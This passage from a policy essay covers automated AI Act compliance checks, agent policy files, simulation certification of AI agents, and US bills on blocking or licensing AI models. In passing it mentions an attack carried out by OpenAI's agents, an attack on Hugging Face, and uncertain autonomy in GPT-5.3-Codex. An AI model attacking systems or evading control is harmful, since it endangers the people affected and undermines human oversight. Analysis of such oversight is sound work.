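The baseline is the rate the provider claimed in its technical file, δ is the drop it will tolerate, and the floor comes from a published benchmark or, once one exists, a harmonised standard. Suppose a provider claims that its chatbot resists 92 per cent of attacks, tolerates a drop of five points, and uses a floor of 80. The chatbot must then resist 87 per cent. If the provider had claimed only 84 per cent, the requirement would be 80, so a provider can lower its requirement by claiming less. Still, the pipeline records all three inputs and their sources, so an assessor can dispute them, which is not possible when a file only describes robustness as "satisfactory".

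Paul and Nandy tried the checks on two business systems and compared the results with an audit by lawyers and engineers. One system was a chatbot, classed as high-risk, that answered 12,000 queries a day. The other wrote marketing copy. The checks found all eight problems the auditors had confirmed in the chatbot and all four in the marketing system. Checking the chatbot took 18 hours of work instead of 72, and people spent 14 of those 18 hours reviewing failures the software had flagged. The full set of checks before deployment adds about 45 minutes to each release.

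The chatbot looked up its answers in a collection of 84,000 documents, which its team rebuilt three times in six weeks. Over that time, the chatbot's rate of made-up answers on a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2 to 7.1 per cent. Nobody had treated the rebuilds as releases, and no new assessment took place because the model had not changed. A check that compared the collection's hash with the one from the last assessment detected the first rebuild.

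The results are promising but limited. They cover only two systems, and Paul and Nandy do not report how often the checks raised false alarms or whether any check stopped a launch. The four hours not spent on human review seem too short to include writing the 43 checks. Three of the four problems in the marketing system also fall under Articles 10, 11 and 15, which apply to high-risk systems. The marketing system was not high-risk, so a pipeline can report a failure where the law imposes no duty.

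The sample size a check requires depends heavily on its wording, and a team in a hurry will prefer wording that allows a smaller sample. The chatbot's team reviewed 50 of 12,000 answers, which the software flagged as far too few to detect a 5 per cent drop in quality with 95 per cent confidence. Paul and Nandy do not give the calculation. If 5 per cent of answers are faulty, a sample of 59 has a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one faulty answer, but estimating the fault rate to within five percentage points can take 385.

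### Duties that resist automation

The 43 checks leave out four parts of the Act: deciding whether a system is high-risk (Article 6), the quality management system (Article 17), the conformity assessment (Article 43) and registration (Article 49). Paul and Nandy treat classification as a legal judgement and the other three as organisational processes. Leaving out Article 6 matters most for enforcement, because a company that wrongly classifies its product as low-risk may never run the checks.

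Koch and Wellbrock propose a test for sorting duties, based on a review of 24 sources. They ask whether software can observe the event in time, whether the rule is clear enough to apply automatically, whether the action could be stopped early enough to help, and whether records could later prove what happened. A duty that meets the first three conditions can be built into the running system. If it meets only the last, auditors can check it afterwards.

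Software can easily enforce a rule that no payment above $500 may leave without approval, but not the Act's requirement that the remaining risk be "acceptable", because people disagree about what is acceptable. Koch and Wellbrock argue that this decision belongs with a board or a human reviewer rather than in software, and that aggressive blocking can make a system less useful without making it more trustworthy. A pipeline can still require a named person's signed decision on the remaining risk, though it cannot judge whether that decision was good.

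### Policy Cards and simulated tests

AI agents need limits on individual actions as well as on releases. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a file that accompanies an agent and lists what it may do, what it may not do, and when it must ask a person. A validator checks the file and can reject a deployment if, for example, a required section is missing. Exceptions need a named approver, a justification and an end date. In the paper's medical example, a remote clinic can depart from the rules for 12 hours if two people approve. This is stricter than most waivers in US federal agencies.

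Mavračić gives worked examples but no field trial. One example includes three rules for a bank's payment agent. The agent may make low-risk payments of up to 2,000 to familiar payees, must ask a person about suspicious payments, and must refuse customers who have failed identity checks. None of these rules covers a low-risk payment of 3,000 to a familiar payee. Another rule in the full card may cover it, but a validator can miss this kind of gap in a file that has every required section.

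Tuan and Sanyal (2026) propose certifying AI agents by simulation in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*. Software generates test situations from a structured description of an industry's rules, and a language model assesses the agent's responses. An agent that passes at least 95 per cent of the tests is approved, one that passes fewer than 80 per cent is not deployed, and a senior human operator decides on those in between.

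Unlike Saparning's minimum, this is an overall pass rate, so a bank's agent could pass 190 of 200 tests and win approval even if all ten failures involved customers on a sanctions list. Tuan and Sanyal also require a certificate's tests to cover 95 per cent of the applicable regulations, but in their experiment, which used 125 legal requirements from the United States and Vietnam, their method covered an average of 48.3 per cent. A common alternative covered 33.1 per cent. They report one practical success, at a Vietnamese bank, where simulation exposed a fault that dropped the accents from names and had caused an agent to miss two matches with a UN sanctions list. The gate that would block uncertified agents is still a proposed design.

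### Whether automation withstands a deadline

Suppose the retailer wants its refund agent live in two days, but the pipeline has blocked it because tests show three wrong refunds in 1,000, above the limit of one. The product manager no longer has to persuade a reviewer, but she can still get around the block. She can ask an engineer to raise the limit to five, which takes a minute, or use the emergency override that most pipelines have for urgent repairs. If the pipeline only checks that a file called "refund test report" exists, somebody can upload one with nothing useful in it.

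Automation improves on the informal reviews in most product teams, where a skipped check may leave no trace. The pipeline records who changed the limit or used the override, and when. This record raises p in the earlier inequality, the chance that somebody catches the breach, provided someone outside the team reads it. Automation also makes an honest team less likely to forget a test.

False alarms can undo this benefit. If each of 43 independent checks wrongly blocks 1 per cent of good releases, the chance that at least one of them blocks a given release is

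1 − 0.99⁴³ ≈ 0.35

A team that makes 40 releases a month would have about 14 wrongly blocked. Its engineers would soon override blocks out of habit, including the block on a release with a real fault.

The retailer can make each way of bypassing the checks harder. It can require someone outside the product line to approve any change to a limit, and give that person the authority to override checks. The pipeline can run the refund tests on cases the team has not seen, instead of accepting an uploaded report. It can also count overrides, so that managers notice when a check needs repair. These measures depend on who has authority in the company, and if the head of online sales controls the pipeline, the agent will probably launch on 20 November.

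### Bills before Congress

A government permit would let a regulator, rather than the company, decide whether a system can be deployed. Under a licensing system like the one for medicines, the developer applies, a regulator examines the evidence, and the product stays off the market until the regulator approves it. The EU's AI Act takes this decision away from the company only where an outside body must certify the system, and the main US proposals of 2026 mostly would not do so.

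The leading federal bill is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Republican Representative Jay Obernolte introduced on 23 July. Democrat Lori Trahan is a cosponsor. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size. The sponsors' summary does not mention a licence. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the text came from a broader package, the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a draft Obernolte and Trahan released in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and that a safety group complained it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

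Another House bill appeared in the same week, after the attack by OpenAI's agents. It would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The government would have to act to stop a model, whereas a licensing regulator can keep a product off the market by withholding approval.

Neither bill is close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced.

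### Anthropic's leaked draft

Anthropic had meanwhile been circulating its own bill to members of Congress, and *Politico* published the confidential text on 16 October. The bill would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or very large damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the bill's thresholds mirror those in California's AI laws.

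The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court for the order, and no other agency or official could suspend a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would also have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objects that the draft does not require the court to weigh the harm from leaving the model available.

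| Proposal | Who decides | If nobody acts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Licence | A regulator, on the developer's application | The model stays off the market |
| "Kill switch" bill | The government | The model stays available |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal court, on the Commerce Department's petition | The model stays available |

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is uncertain, as it was about the autonomy of GPT-5.3-Codex. Suppose tests suggest a 30 per cent chance that a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon. A court would allow the release if the government had to show that the danger was more likely than not, but a regulator would refuse it if the developer had to show that the model was safe.

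Anthropic's draft would have independent evaluators check developers' models, but the evaluators could certify their own competence and take payment from the developer, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits, and the Gujarat experiment on pollution auditors supports his expectation. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk, which is longer than the attack on Hugging Face lasted.

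The draft would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including California's SB 53. Hashim writes that FRONTIER would do much the same, but that Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so stronger rules would need another act of Congress. But Hashim considers the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research better than FRONTIER's.

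Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that the draft bill's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which Cimino also said the draft left out some things the company would like to see in law. Mowshowitz accepts that an opening offer need not include everything but thinks this one showed that Anthropic would settle for far too little. His criticism is fair, because Anthropic was publicly warning about the same risks.

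The critics understate the case for the court. Hashim himself attributes the draft to a company that "a capricious executive branch" has targeted. An official who can block any model could block one because its maker has annoyed the president, and an independent judge is a reasonable protection against that. But the model need not stay on sale while the judge considers the case. Congress could let an agency suspend a model for, say, ten days and require a court order for anything longer, an arrangement close to the emergency orders in California's proposed ASSURE Act.

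### For and against prior approval

The best-known case of a regulator withholding approval despite a planned launch date is that of the sedative thalidomide. In 1960, Richardson-Merrell applied to sell the drug in the United States and hoped to have it on the market by Christmas. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking for better safety data despite repeated pressure from the company. Doctors elsewhere then linked the drug to severe birth defects, and it never went on general sale in the United States. Under the law at the time, approval was automatic after 60 days unless the agency objected, so the drug could have been approved if the reviewer had done nothing. In 1962, Congress began requiring the agency's explicit approval.

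This gate did not stop Richardson-Merrell from giving thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors for what it called trials, and some of their patients had babies harmed by the drug. A licensing law for AI would therefore need firm limits on pilot deployments.

Prior approval, like the hospital's access key, can take the decision to deploy away from a team under pressure, if customers, cloud providers and insurers refuse to deal with unlicensed systems. It also gives developers a reason to produce good evidence early, because weak evidence would delay their launch. It applies before anyone is hurt, which matters most for harms that a recall cannot reverse.

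There are also serious objections to requiring permits. In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the 1962 law had sharply reduced the number of new medicines and cost patients more than it saved them, although later researchers disputed how much of the decline the law had caused. Officials are blamed more often for approving harmful products than for delaying useful ones, so they tend to be cautious. Delaying approval of a triage tool, for example, could mean that doctors keep missing heart attacks it would have caught.

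Requiring a licence for every change to a chatbot's documents, prompts and model would overwhelm most regulators. Colorado, for example, budgeted for less than half a post to implement its whole act. A licence would also do little about a model whose weights anyone can already download from abroad. The "moat" objection to stronger state rules applies to licences too.

The lack of agreed tests is the strongest objection to licensing AI in general, because a regulator without them has to rely on the applicant's own measurements or on instinct. The objection is weaker for narrow uses. The hospital can count how many intensive-care patients its triage tool misses, and a regulator could set a limit on that number. For the most capable general models, the tests are poorer, but the possible harm is far greater and only a handful of companies would need to apply. Licensing these models seems justified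 if the regulator has its own evaluators and a deadline for each decision, and if a court can review refusals. For the retailer's refund agent, a well-run pipeline would be enough, with someone outside the sales team controlling the override.
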